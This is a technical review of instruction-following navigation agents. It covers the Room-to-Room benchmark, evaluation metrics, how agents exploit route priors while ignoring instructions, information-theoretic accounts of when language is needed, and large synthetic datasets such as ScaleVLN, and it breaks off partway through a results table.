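# Large synthetic datasets and targeted grounding methods in instruction-following navigation

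## The navigation task, the shortcut and the two proposed cures

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent moves through a building or outdoor scene by following a written instruction and using what it sees. The agent is a program, usually a neural network in a simulator, and the long-term aim is a robot that goes where a person tells it to go. Human instructions are expensive because someone has to look at every route and describe it. Since about 2022, researchers have therefore trained agents on millions of routes with instructions written by models, and success rates in simulation have climbed close to human level. But an agent can often reach the right place without using the instruction, so it is unclear whether the larger datasets teach agents to follow directions or only to guess better where directions usually lead.

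### One episode of Room-to-Room

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room (R2R), the benchmark that most of this research uses. R2R uses Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramas from 90 buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. Each panorama is a viewpoint where the agent can stand, and a navigation graph links viewpoints that have a clear path between them. On average, a graph has 117 viewpoints and a viewpoint has about four links.

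In one R2R episode the agent starts at the foot of some stairs with a 32-word instruction. It has to go up, pass a piano, continue through the archway ahead and turn right where the hallway ends at some pictures and a table. The last sentence is "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall." The agent has no map of the building. At each step it receives the panorama around it, which Kamath, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *A New Path*, encode as 36 separate views, and it picks one of the neighbouring viewpoints. The simulator moves it there at once, with no walking in between. The agent can also choose to stop, which ends the episode. Counting the stop action, it has about five options at a time. (The first R2R agents had to turn and tilt a camera in 30-degree steps. Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, replaced this with the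 direct choice among viewpoints.)

Each R2R route is the shortest path on the graph between a sampled start and goal, mostly in different rooms. The dataset includes only paths of at least 5 metres with four to six links, which leaves 7,189 routes averaging about 10 metres. Paid workers wrote three instructions for each route, 21,567 in all, averaging 29 words. They were told that the robot did not have to follow the exact path as long as it reached the goal.

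### Training by imitation

An instruction-trajectory pair, the basic unit of training data, is one route and one text that describes it. In imitation learning, the agent assigns a probability to each available action, and training adjusts the network to make the action an expert would take more probable. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, in which the agent stays on the recorded route throughout training, so a route with six decisions gives six training examples.

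An agent trained in this way never sees, during training, the places it would reach after a mistake. Student forcing and the related method DAgger address this by letting the agent act on its own predictions and labelling each viewpoint it visits with the correct next move. On R2R, that move is the first step of the shortest path from the viewpoint to the goal, regardless of what the instruction mentions along the route.

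Neither version has a term that measures whether the agent used the words. The loss falls whenever the predicted action matches the expert's, so the agent can lower it by learning any regularity that helps predict the expert's actions.

R2R has 61 training buildings. Researchers test agents on new routes in those buildings ("seen") and on routes in buildings absent from training ("unseen"), with 11 unseen buildings for validation and 18 for the final test. The distinction mattered from the start, as Anderson and colleagues' student-forced agent succeeded in 38.6% of seen validation episodes and 21.8% of unseen ones.

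### How researchers score an agent

Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal, or roughly one viewpoint away. Oracle success also counts episodes in which the agent comes that close but doesn't stop there. The difference between the two measures how often an agent walks past its destination. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, argued that an explicit stop signal is essential because without one an agent gets credit for reaching the goal by chance.

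The same working group defined SPL, success weighted by path length, to penalise detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the shortest distance from start to goal and pᵢ is the distance the agent covered. An agent has an SPL of 0.5 if it always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary, or if it succeeds half the time and takes the shortest route whenever it does.

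SR and SPL depend on where the agent ends up and how far it went, and not on which way it took. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed two scores that compare the whole path with the described one. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lines up the points of two paths in order, in whatever way gives the smallest total distance between matched points. The normalised version is

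nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| · d))

where |R| is the number of points in the described path and d is the success threshold, 3 metres on R2R. An identical path scores 1. If the described path has seven points and the agent's path runs 1 metre from each of them, the total is 7 and nDTW is exp(−1/3), or about 0.72. At 3 metres from each point it is about 0.37. The second score, sDTW, equals nDTW when the episode succeeds and zero when it fails.

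On the R2R test set, people following the instructions reach 86% SR and 76% SPL, and a random agent reaches 13% and 12% (Hahn, Raj and Rehg, 2023, *Which way is 'right'?*). The people navigated in first person by clicking on nearby viewpoints. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* that they never had the full panorama that current agents receive, so the human figure is not an upper limit for agents. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now exceed 85% in simulated unseen buildings.

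The random agent turns to a random heading and then makes five forward moves, which is about the length of an R2R route. It reaches 16.3% SR on the unseen validation buildings. On the same buildings, Ilharco and colleagues tested a random agent that also walked a typical number of steps but picked a random neighbouring viewpoint at each step. It succeeded in 5.1% of episodes. Walking roughly straight ahead for the usual distance therefore triples the score, without any training or instructions.

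### Reaching the kitchen without reading

Habits of this kind make up an exploration prior, a set of learned expectations about where routes usually lead and stop. An agent can use this prior without an instruction. For example, an agent in a bedroom might be told to leave the room, follow the corridor and stop in the kitchen. If the bedroom has one door and the only corridor runs to the kitchen, an agent that has learned to leave bedrooms, keep to corridors and stop after about five moves in a different sort of room will reach the kitchen without using the instruction. It scores a success, with perfect SPL and nDTW. If the instruction instead tells it to stop halfway along the corridor, by the linen cupboard, it will still go to the kitchen.

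A person in an unfamiliar house also relies on such a prior, so having one is not a defect. The prior becomes a language-ignoring shortcut when the agent follows it instead of the instruction and still scores well.

In *Take the Scenic Route*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2020) measured how well an agent could navigate by habit alone. They took a large set of generated shortest-path routes in the training buildings and counted how often the routes crossed each link of the navigation graph. Then they built an agent that received no language input and took the most common link out of its current viewpoint, five times in a row. In seen buildings it succeeded in 35% of episodes, compared with 12% for five random steps and 66% for a trained agent with both vision and language. Link counts alone were therefore enough to reach more than half of the trained agent's success rate. The counts don't carry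 over to new buildings, where an agent has to rely on more general habits about how rooms connect, such as bedrooms and corridors.

R2R's shortest-path rule makes guessing easier. Zhou, Liu and Mu (2021), in *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, calculate that with about four links per viewpoint and four to six moves, there are between 283 and 4,750 possible routes from a given start. If every route is a shortest path, however, the start and goal almost always determine the route, so the choice shrinks to about 117 destinations. The 3-metre tolerance reduces it further. Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Stay on the Path* that reaching the destination is different from following the instruction, and that an agent that ignores the language but goes straight to the goal gets a perfect SPL. nDTW does not fix this on R2R, because the described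 path is also the shortest one, so an agent that guesses the goal and goes straight there matches the path as well.

Zhou and colleagues object to calling this a flaw in the data, because people who give directions tend to choose the shortest path, or a few shortest-path stretches joined end to end, and an agent would be foolish to ignore that. They checked the claim on two later datasets with longer and less direct routes, and found 0.21 and 0.25 shortest-path stretches per step, compared with 0.79 for random routes in the same buildings. The regularity is therefore probably real, and using it raises performance. But this does not help with the question of grounding, because when the habit and the instruction lead to the same place, a success is no evidence about which of them the agent followed.

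### More data, or different training

One proposed cure for the shortcut is scale. Fried and colleagues trained an instruction generator, called a speaker, on the human-written pairs and used it to describe new routes in the training buildings. Later researchers also added buildings. ScaleVLN, the dataset of Wang and colleagues, has 4.9 million pairs from more than 1,200 buildings. The argument for scale is roughly that an agent can memorise the usual routes in 61 buildings but not in a thousand, and that what it memorises in one building doesn't help in the next. Since the instruction is informative in every building, the agent should learn to rely on it.

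The weakness of adding buildings is that general habits help an agent guess in the new ones too. Corridors lead to kitchens in a thousand buildings much as they do in 61, and an agent that has seen the thousand will better estimate how often. If the added routes are also shortest paths, as in ScaleVLN's R2R-style data, the rule that makes guessing easy still applies.

The other cure is a targeted grounding method, a training objective or data change designed to make actions depend on the instruction. Yu and colleagues sampled random walks that never revisited a viewpoint and used an instruction generator to describe them. At 96% of viewpoints, the outgoing links then became about equally common, so an agent could gain almost nothing by favoring the most-used link. With training otherwise the same, SR in unseen buildings was 38.9%, against 33.8% with extra shortest paths. In seen buildings,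 where favoring common links had helped, SR fell from 54.0% to 53.0%. Hahn and colleagues tried changing the training procedure, after finding that some well-performing systems relied almost entirely on the nouns in an instruction.

Both approaches may use generated instructions and add a lot of data. The disagreement is about whether large, varied datasets are enough, or whether researchers also have to remove the reward for guessing.

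### Why a higher success rate is not enough

The improvement that Yu and colleagues obtained fits their explanation that the agent relied more on language, but it also fits others. Random walks pass through parts of a building that shortest paths seldom reach, so the agent might have learned more about what buildings look like. SR cannot separate these explanations, since it rises whether an agent gets better at reading instructions, recognising rooms or guessing. Jain and colleagues also noticed that many early generated instructions described the start or end of a route clearly but did not match the path in the middle. Training on them still raised scores.

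A more direct check is to remove the instruction. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) replaced the language input with zeros and left the rest of the network unchanged. They argued that comparison with a random agent is too easy a test, because a trained network learns regularities that are absent from random behaviour, such as typical route length. An agent's success rate without the instruction is its *no-instruction score*, and its *instruction gain* is its success rate with the instruction minus that score. In their student-forced R2R experiment, the success rates in unseen buildings were 21.8% with the instruction and 13.3% without it, a gain of 8.5 points.

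An invented example shows how SR and the gain can move in opposite directions:

| Invented agent | SR with instruction | No-instruction score | Instruction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on R2R alone | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Trained on many more routes | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| Trained on R2R with a grounding method | 65% | 32% | 33 points |

The agent with more routes clearly has the highest success rate (SR). However, its SR rose by only 12 points while its no-instruction score rose by 15, so the instruction now adds slightly less than before. The agent with the grounding method reaches fewer goals, but a larger share of its successes depends on the instruction.

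The gain is also an imperfect measure of how much of the instruction an agent uses. It cannot exceed 100 minus the no-instruction score, so it shrinks on a benchmark where guessing works well. In the bedroom episode, reading every word would add nothing to an agent's gain, because the agent would have reached the kitchen anyway. An agent can also have a large gain while reading very little. If it picks out the word "kitchen" and ignores the rest, it may still do much better than an agent with no text.

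The score's meaning also depends on whether researchers remove the instructions before training or only at test time. Thomason and colleagues trained a separate agent without language, which measures how much of the benchmark an agent can solve by habit. Blanking the text only at test time measures what an agent trained with instructions does without one, and a low score may then mean only that the empty input disrupted the network.

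## Theory: when more data makes the instruction necessary

The instruction gain measures an agent after training. Researchers can also estimate from the training data alone how much better an agent could predict the recorded actions with the instruction than without it. If the difference is close to zero, using the instruction barely lowers the imitation loss, however many examples the dataset contains. Much of the recent theory comes from work on robot arms, but it also applies to navigation because both fields use the same kind of model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a pretrained vision-language model fine-tuned to output robot actions, whether for a gripper or a wheeled robot.

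### What the instruction adds to the picture

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, use the term posterior collapse for a policy that learns to ignore language and infers its task from the observation. (The term comes from research on variational autoencoders, generative networks whose decoder can learn to ignore the code it receives.) Their example is an image of a chest of drawers. The likeliest task is to open a drawer, so a policy can act correctly without an instruction. They argue that a policy has reason to attend to the instruction only if the instruction contains information about the action that the observation lacks. The measure of this is conditional mutual information:

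I(a; l | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | l, o)

Here a is the action, l the instruction and o the observation. H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. For options with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely exits has 2. H(a | o) is the uncertainty about the next action for someone who sees only the observation. H(a | l, o) is the uncertainty that remains after they also read the instruction.

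The usual imitation loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the agent assigns to the expert's action. The lowest loss an agent can reach is H(a | o) without the instruction and H(a | l, o) with it. The difference, I(a; l | o), is the most that reading the instruction can lower the loss.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, use this to explain the shortcut. They write the same quantity in terms of the instruction's entropy, as H(l | o) − H(l | a, o), which cannot exceed H(l | o). If the instruction can nearly always be inferred from the image, H(l | o) is at most a small number ε. The best vision-only policy then has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy with language. Since a policy that ignores one input is simpler, they expect training to settle on the vision-only policy. *APT* (2026) repeats the analysis and attributes the shortcut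 to the newly initialised part of the network that produces actions, which learns it when trained together with the language model.

Xu and colleagues also tried to measure H(l | o) by training a classifier to name the instruction from one random video frame. The result was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ on part of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, with ten instructions, and 0.072 on their own pick-and-place data, with 75 instructions. Both figures probably understate the ambiguity a robot faces at the start of a task, because later frames show the gripper already at the target and a classifier can be overconfident about scenes it has trained on. In the pick-and-place scenes, the target is chosen at random from four objects on the table, so the opening frame should leave about 2 bits of uncertainty.

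*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction more directly by training one policy with the instructions hidden and another with them visible. In three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, each scene has only one task. The policy without instructions succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of attempts in these groups, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the policy with instructions. In the fourth group, several tasks share the same arrangement of objects, so a bowl might belong in the drawer or on the stove. There the policy without instructions succeeded in only 9.8% of attempts, compared with 97.4% for the policy with instructions.

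Lian and colleagues conclude that standard imitation learning cannot solve the problem and that training needs a new objective. Their 97.4% result is evidence against the general form of this claim, because standard imitation learning achieved it when the scene did not determine the task. When the scene fully determines the instruction, however, I(a; l | o) is zero in the training data under any objective.

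A policy that ignores the instruction may still encode it internally. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the prompt type from the internal activations of several VLAs with over 99% accuracy, even though the models' behaviour hardly changed with the prompt. The models used the prompt mainly when the scene did not determine the goal.

### A junction with four exits

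Suppose a navigation agent stands at a viewpoint with four exits, and the recorded routes take each exit equally often. Then H(a | o) is 2 bits. An instruction generator describes the routes but is noisy, naming the right exit 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. After reading, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.36 bits

so the instruction carries 2 − 1.36, or about 0.64 bits.

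Now suppose the generator never makes a mistake, but 90% of the recorded routes take the same exit and the rest divide evenly among the other three. H(a | o) is then only about 0.63 bits, which is all the uncertainty a perfect instruction can remove. A strong bias toward one exit therefore reduces the information an instruction can provide by about as much as a generator that is wrong three times in ten.

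| Recorded routes | Instruction | Information | Best accuracy without it | Best accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits equally common | Always right | 2.00 bits | 25% | 100% |
| Exits equally common | Right 70% of the time | 0.64 bits | 25% | 70% |
| One exit 90% of the time | Always right | 0.63 bits | 90% | 100% |
| One exit 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time | 0.16 bits | 90% | 90% |

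The last row combines the two problems. When the instruction names one of the rare exits, the usual exit is still the right answer 75% of the time, because generator errors on the usual route outnumber the routes that really go elsewhere. An agent that always picks the most likely action should therefore take the usual exit regardless of the instruction, even though reading it would lower the training loss slightly, by 0.16 bits.

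The two middle rows have almost the same mutual information but very different instruction gains, 45 and 10 points. So mutual information doesn't determine instruction gain, although the two are related.

The figures in the table don't depend on the number of recordings. If the same process produces a thousand examples at this junction or a million, the proportions and entropies stay the same. More examples can bring an agent closer to the limit set by those entropies. With few examples, it may not learn which exit "the second door on the left" refers to, or it may see the junction only once and memorise what happened there. But even an agent that learns perfectly from a million examples gains at most 0.63 bits from instructions at the junction with the 90% habit. Changing that figure requires changing which routes and instructions occur at the junction.

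### Adding instructions for routes nobody took

Glossop and colleagues change the training data with counterfactual labels, which are instructions for something the robot could have done at a point in the recording but did not. For example, if the robot turned right toward a hallway, a vision-language model might propose going left to a door. The model also supplies a short "atomic" command, such as "turn left", and a small separate policy converts this command into a motion. They then add the new instruction and motion to the training data as an alternative ending to the recorded route.

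Their argument for why this should help starts from the atomic commands. For navigation there are six: turn right, turn left, adjust right, adjust left, go forward and stop. A simple rule can recover the command from a recorded motion by checking how sharply the robot turned and how far it went. Since the command, lᵃ, is a summary of the motion, it cannot contain more information about the instruction than the motion does. This is the data processing inequality, and it gives

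I(a; l | o) ≥ I(lᵃ; l | o) = H(lᵃ | o) − H(lᵃ | l, o)

The paper prints a strict "greater than", but the correct relation is "at least", because the two sides are equal when the command captures everything in the motion that relates to the instruction. The first term on the right is large when many commands occur at the same observation, and the second is small when the full instruction settles which command applies. The bound is zero if a viewpoint has only one recorded continuation. Adding three counterfactual endings raises it to 2 bits if all four endings are equally common and each has its own command and instruction. With six commands, the bound cannot exceed log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

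In the counterfactual examples, however, the motions come from the commands rather than the other way round. For a chain from instruction to command to motion, the data processing inequality puts an upper bound on the information, since the motion can lose some of what the command contained. The "at least" then holds only if the command can be recovered from the motion. If the small policy sometimes drives straight ahead when told to turn left, the calculated bound may be too high. Glossop and colleagues report that this policy follows its commands very well, so the error may be small.

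Mutual information also doesn't measure whether an instruction is correct. If a generator always swapped "left" and "right", its data would have the same mutual information, and an agent trained on it would rely on the words but turn the wrong way when people gave it directions. This matters in practice because 11 human judges rated only about 70% of the counterfactual labels as accurate.

Glossop and colleagues call the link between their method and these quantities "heuristic". The bound describes a dataset, and a network trained on that dataset may not extract all the information available. The network may also get most of the information from a single word, such as "left" at the junction. In their trials on real robots, success was higher with counterfactual labels, which supports the approach but does not verify the bound.

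### Sampling every short route through a building

Navigation datasets can avoid the one-task-per-scene problem without counterfactual labels. A navigation graph makes it easy to list many routes through the same place, and each route gets its own instruction. One route may start in the hall and turn left into the kitchen, while another passes the same viewpoint and goes upstairs. The more ways routes continue from a viewpoint, the higher H(a | o) is, and the more information an accurate instruction can add. In ScaleVLN, Wang and colleagues used every shortest route with three to five intermediate viewpoints.

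As a rough estimate, with about six viewpoints per route, each viewpoint in the R2R dataset of Anderson and colleagues lies on about four routes on average. ScaleVLN has 4.9 million routes over some 150,000 square metres. If its graphs have about 1.16 viewpoints per square metre throughout, as Wang and colleagues measured for one of their two building collections, each viewpoint lies on roughly 170 routes. An agent could memorise four continuations from a place as separate cases. With 170, it will see almost the same view followed by many different correct actions, and it can distinguish these cases only by the instruction or the earlier part of the route.

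That earlier part of the route removes some of the gain. The agent of Kamath and colleagues, like most current ones, receives its full history of views and actions as well as the current panorama, so the relevant uncertainty is H(a | o) with the history included in o. Suppose an agent arrives at the four-exit junction through one of the exits. A shortest route never doubles back, so three exits remain and the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1.58. If one of the three leads to a viewpoint directly linked to the previous viewpoint, no shortest route uses that exit either, because the direct link is shorter. That leaves two exits and at most 1 bit. Counting moves also reduces the uncertainty. On routes with four to six links, an agent that does so can rule out stopping before the fourth move and continuing after the sixth.

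Listing every short route also doesn't make the exits equally common, because an exit's share of the routes depends on how many destinations lie behind it. If a corridor leads to nine possible destinations and the only other exit leads to a closet, 90% of the routes take the corridor, and the entropy of the choice is 0.47 bits. So exhaustive sampling can reproduce the strong habit from the junction example.

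The route counts by Zhou and colleagues correspond to 8 to 12 bits of uncertainty over a whole episode if all routes from a starting point are equally likely, and to just under 7 bits if only shortest paths count. A route's uncertainty is the sum of the uncertainties at its successive decisions, so an agent that had memorised the building would face at most a little over 1 bit per decision across about six decisions. An agent in an unfamiliar building is less certain because it cannot tell which routes are shortest.

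One bit per decision is well above the near-zero values that Xu and colleagues assume for robot arms. The theory therefore predicts that navigation agents trained on densely sampled routes will use the instruction where routes branch and rely on habit where they don't, rather than ignore language altogether. It also predicts that adding routes sampled in the same way will not change this balance much.

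### Datasets made of separate parts

Large datasets often combine smaller ones from different places. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied the effect of this in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. In the 27-part version they analysed, only 165 of 182,158 tasks occur in more than one part. Three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part. Despite the size of the collection, all three went to pick up a Coke can, a task from another part.

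Their theory divides what a robot observes into task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the positions of objects, and irrelevant factors v, such as the camera angle and the background. A shortcut becomes possible when v predicts u. They measure this dependence with normalised mutual information, 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)), which runs from 0 to 1. Unlike with Glossop and colleagues' quantity, a low value is good here, because it means the irrelevant factors are poor predictors of the task-relevant ones.

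Consider two equally large parts with no values in common, for instance one set of instructions recorded only from the left and another set recorded only from the right. Within each part, u and v are independent. Seeing v then reveals which part an example comes from, which is exactly 1 bit of information about u, and reveals nothing more. H(u) equals the average of its entropies in the two parts plus the same 1 bit, and H(v) works the same way. Putting these together gives

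normalised information = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies inside the parts. If each part has a single instruction and a single camera angle, C is 0 and the value is 1. With two equally likely values of each factor in each part, C is 4 and the value is 0.5. With eight, C is 12 and it falls to 0.25.

Xing and colleagues read this as showing that diversity inside the parts weakens the shortcut. But the shared information stays at exactly 1 bit throughout, and only the total it is divided by grows. An agent can still tell which half of the data it is in as easily as before, but knowing this now narrows the task to eight instructions instead of one.

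If the two parts overlap, they give an upper bound instead:

normalised information ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

K is the total probability of the values that the parts share, summed over both factors and both parts, so it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. When C is 4, the bound is 0.5 when K is 0, 0.33 when K is 2, and 0 when K is 4. But the proof holds only if each shared value is equally common in both parts. Suppose the left camera and instruction A each appear in 90% of one part's recordings, and the right camera and instruction B each appear in 90% of the other's, with the alternatives making up the rest. All values occur in both parts, so K is 4 and the formula gives 0, but the actual value is 0.32. A few shared examples therefore don't remove a correlation if the proportions remain lopsided.

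This doesn't explain why a network would rely on the visual cue when the image and the text both predict the action. Xing and colleagues suggest that it learns from the input that varies more. In a linear model that starts with all weights at zero, the first update to each factor's weight is proportional to that factor's covariance with the action, which grows when the factor's values are further apart. The sub-datasets in Open X-Embodiment differ much more in their images than in their instructions.

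### The bowl and the two bags

Xing and colleagues first tested the theory on LIBERO tasks in which a simulated arm puts a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, which the instruction mentions. The researchers built a dataset in two parts, each combining one range of camera angles with one set of bowl positions, and then tested each set of positions from the other part's angles. They varied the width of the camera ranges, the distance between them, the number of bowl positions in each part (one to five) and how much the two parts' positions were mixed. Each task had 200 demonstrations. The three policies were Diffusion Policy, which receives no language, the small VLA MiniVLA, and π₀, a larger VLA pretrained on a lot of robot data.

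When the parts were narrow and far apart, all three policies, even the pretrained π₀, relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded in the swapped tests. As each part became more diverse or the parts got closer together, the policies first stopped going to the wrong place and then began to succeed. The one exception was that more bowl positions didn't help Diffusion Policy. The researchers attribute this to its lack of language input.

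In another comparison, more diversity reduced performance. When MiniVLA trained with ten camera angles, one for each task, instead of two, its success in the swapped tests fell to zero. The theory explains this well, because with ten separate parts the camera angle carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the task, compared with 1 bit for two parts.

These simulations test the effect of camera angle more than the use of language, because Xing and colleagues had removed a second bowl from the scenes. A policy could find the only bowl and put it on the plate without using the instruction. Their experiment with a real arm tests grounding more directly. A tissue bag and a snack bag were both on the table, and the instruction named the one to put on a plate. They fine-tuned π₀ on 20 demonstrations with the tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 with the snack bag, all from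 the right. They then tested it with the cameras swapped, with ten trials per condition. Human raters scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly followed the camera cue, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object seen from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
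| The same two bags, with generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

In the original data, the camera view determined the instruction, so H(l | o) was zero and reading the instruction had no value. The third object gave each view two possible instructions, which raises H(l | o) to as much as 1 bit. The robot still never saw the snack bag task from the left camera during training, yet it usually carried it out in the test. Part of the improvement could come from having more demonstrations, but the generated images also helped, and they involved no new recordings. With so few trials, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

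A similar experiment with a banana and a watermelon used image editing to swap the objects between two scenes. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in a comparable simulation.

### More scenes, more wordings, more instructions per scene

Researchers use "diversity" to describe several different changes to a dataset. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues that more data reduces shortcuts "only when it introduces the relevant variation". Adding new scenes, new wordings or new instructions within the same scene affects a model's use of instructions differently.

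More scenes make it harder to memorise which action belongs to which view. But a new building with only one recorded route adds nothing to I(a; l | o), because the building's appearance already identifies the route. Lian and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained on two varied collections of real robot recordings. Hiding the instructions raised the training loss only from 0.08 to 0.13, so the policy could infer much of what to do from the training scenes alone. In a simulator that looked different from those scenes, however, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the standard model with instructions reached a 55.2% success rate. This large difference in behaviour, despite the small difference in loss, weakens Xu and colleagues' inference that a policy will ignore language when the possible gain from using it is small.

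Paraphrasing an instruction doesn't make it more necessary. In a scene with one possible task, a policy can ignore the instruction, however many wordings it has. If there are four equally likely exits, giving each one five equally likely descriptions instead of one raises H(l | o) from 2 bits to 4.3, but the instruction still carries only 2 bits about which exit to take. Paraphrases may still be useful for robustness. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) uses a vision-language model to turn "pick up the blue coffee mug" into versions such as "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". It argues that policies trained on few phrasings become too sensitive to the exact words, which may well be true.

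More instructions per scene raise the quantity directly, provided they call for different actions. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a robot-arm benchmark. It defines scene entropy as the uncertainty about the task given the initial scene, and calculates 0.88 bits for LIBERO. Its own benchmark reaches 3.78 bits, with 75 tasks in only six scene configurations, four of which have 16 tasks each. As the theory predicts, π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, relied on the instruction. In scenes where the robot had to pick out an object by its position relative to others, it chose correctly 99.1% of the time with the instruction and 16.0% with an empty one.

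But when the researchers swapped the objects' positions and kept the instructions the same, the score fell to 45.5%. The policy needed the instruction to tell its training tasks apart, but it could do that by treating each sentence as a label for a memorised movement. Mutual information can be just as high for a policy that does this as for one that understands what "to the left of" means.

Guo and colleagues then varied demonstrations and wordings separately, on 16 tasks involving the colour, size and shape of objects:

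| Change in the training data | Familiar tests | Objects swapped | New instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 demonstrations per task | 88.4% | 69.8% | 33.5% | 39.8% |
| 50 demonstrations per task | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| 1 wording per task | 93.1% | 72.8% | 31.6% | 41.5% |
| 5 wordings per task | 93.1% | 79.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |

The percentages measure how often the policy went for the right target. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised every score by about four to six points but left the gap between familiar tests and new instructions at about 55 points. Extra wordings helped when objects had moved but made almost no difference on new instructions in a familiar layout. Guo and colleagues did not vary the number of training layouts, so it is still unknown whether a policy trained on many scenes, with many instructions for each, would learn what the words mean.

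## Experiments that add buildings and routes

A scanned building has no navigation graph, routes or text, so the large navigation datasets were built by automating every step from scan to training example. Experiments then varied the number of buildings, the number of routes and the image quality, and measured the effect on the success rate (SR) in unseen buildings.

### From a scan to a training example

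ScaleVLN is the best documented of these datasets. Wang and colleagues built it and trained an agent on it in seven steps:

1. They took 800 buildings from HM3D, a collection of scanned homes, shops and offices, and 491 from an older collection called Gibson. Together these have about 7.5 times the floor area of R2R's 61 training buildings.
2. For each building, a program scatters far more viewpoints than necessary over the open floor and merges those within about a metre of each other, which tends to leave one in the middle of each free area. It links viewpoints up to 5 metres apart, with at most five links each at first, and then refines the graph until every link is walkable and every viewpoint is reachable.
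3. Images rendered from a 3D scan often have holes and smears. A generative network learns to repair them from pairs of rendered and camera images of the same places in Matterport3D.
4. The program lists every shortest route with three to five intermediate viewpoints, which gives 2.89 million routes in HM3D and 2.05 million in Gibson.
5. A small instruction generator, which learned from R2R's human-written pairs, writes one instruction for each route.
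6. In pretraining, the agent predicts the next action on these routes and fills in missing words in the instructions. The agent is DUET, an existing model that builds a map of the viewpoints as it moves.
7. In fine-tuning, the agent trains with DAgger on the human-written R2R instructions, with or without some of the synthetic ones.

The links in these graphs average 1.4 metres, so a synthetic route covers roughly 6 to 8 metres, compared with 10 metres for an R2R route with the same number of decisions. Pretraining runs for 20,000 updates of 256 examples each, a total of 5.1 million examples, which is enough to use each synthetic pair about once.

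### Other kinds of routes and instructions

Chen, Guhur and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Unlabeled 3D Environments for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, had already used 900 HM3D buildings to make HM3D-AutoVLN (AutoVLN for short), a dataset of 217,703 examples. Their main target was REVERIE, a benchmark in which the instruction names an object, such as a cushion on a living-room sofa, and the agent has to find it without directions. To locate objects, they used an image model to label each view and a program to combine the labels from different views of the same spot. Combining the labels raised the share that were correct from 37% to 58% in a manual check of 300 objects. For each object, the program picked a starting point four to nine links away and took the shortest path. A fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, then wrote the instruction from the last panorama alone.

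These instructions contain no information about the route to the goal. At a junction, "living room" helps only an agent that knows where living rooms tend to be, so the data by design favors agents with this kind of exploration prior. But to reach the right object, the agent still has to understand which room and object the instruction names.

Kamath and colleagues built their dataset of 4.2 million pairs for Room-across-Room (RxR), a benchmark with 126,000 human instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. RxR's routes are longer than R2R's, and some take detours. The researchers used the panoramas supplied with 491 Gibson buildings, so they only had to work out which panoramas to link. They trained a network on Matterport3D to recognise walkable directions in a panorama and combined its predictions with the obstacles in the scan. In Matterport3D's validation buildings, 69.5% of the links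 this method proposed were correct, and it found 71.3% of the real ones.

Each route is the shortest path that visits three randomly chosen panoramas. The 1.06 million routes average 19.3 metres. An instruction generator called Marky described each route in three languages, giving 3.2 million instruction-route pairs. The training data also includes a million existing Marky instructions for R2R's training buildings. The agent, MARVAL, is a plain transformer trained only by imitation.

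The three-point rule removes the regularity that makes R2R routes easy to guess. When a route passes through a third, arbitrary place, the start and goal no longer determine the path, so an accurate description should carry more information about each turn. Kamath and colleagues did not train a second agent on ordinary shortest paths in the same buildings, so their experiments do not measure how much the rule contributes.

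### More buildings or more routes

Wang and colleagues varied the numbers of HM3D buildings and routes separately. Each agent in the table was pretrained on the data shown and on R2R, and fine-tuned on R2R alone:

| Added buildings | Added routes | SR, unseen buildings | SPL, unseen | SR, seen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.9% | 62.8% | 76.9% |
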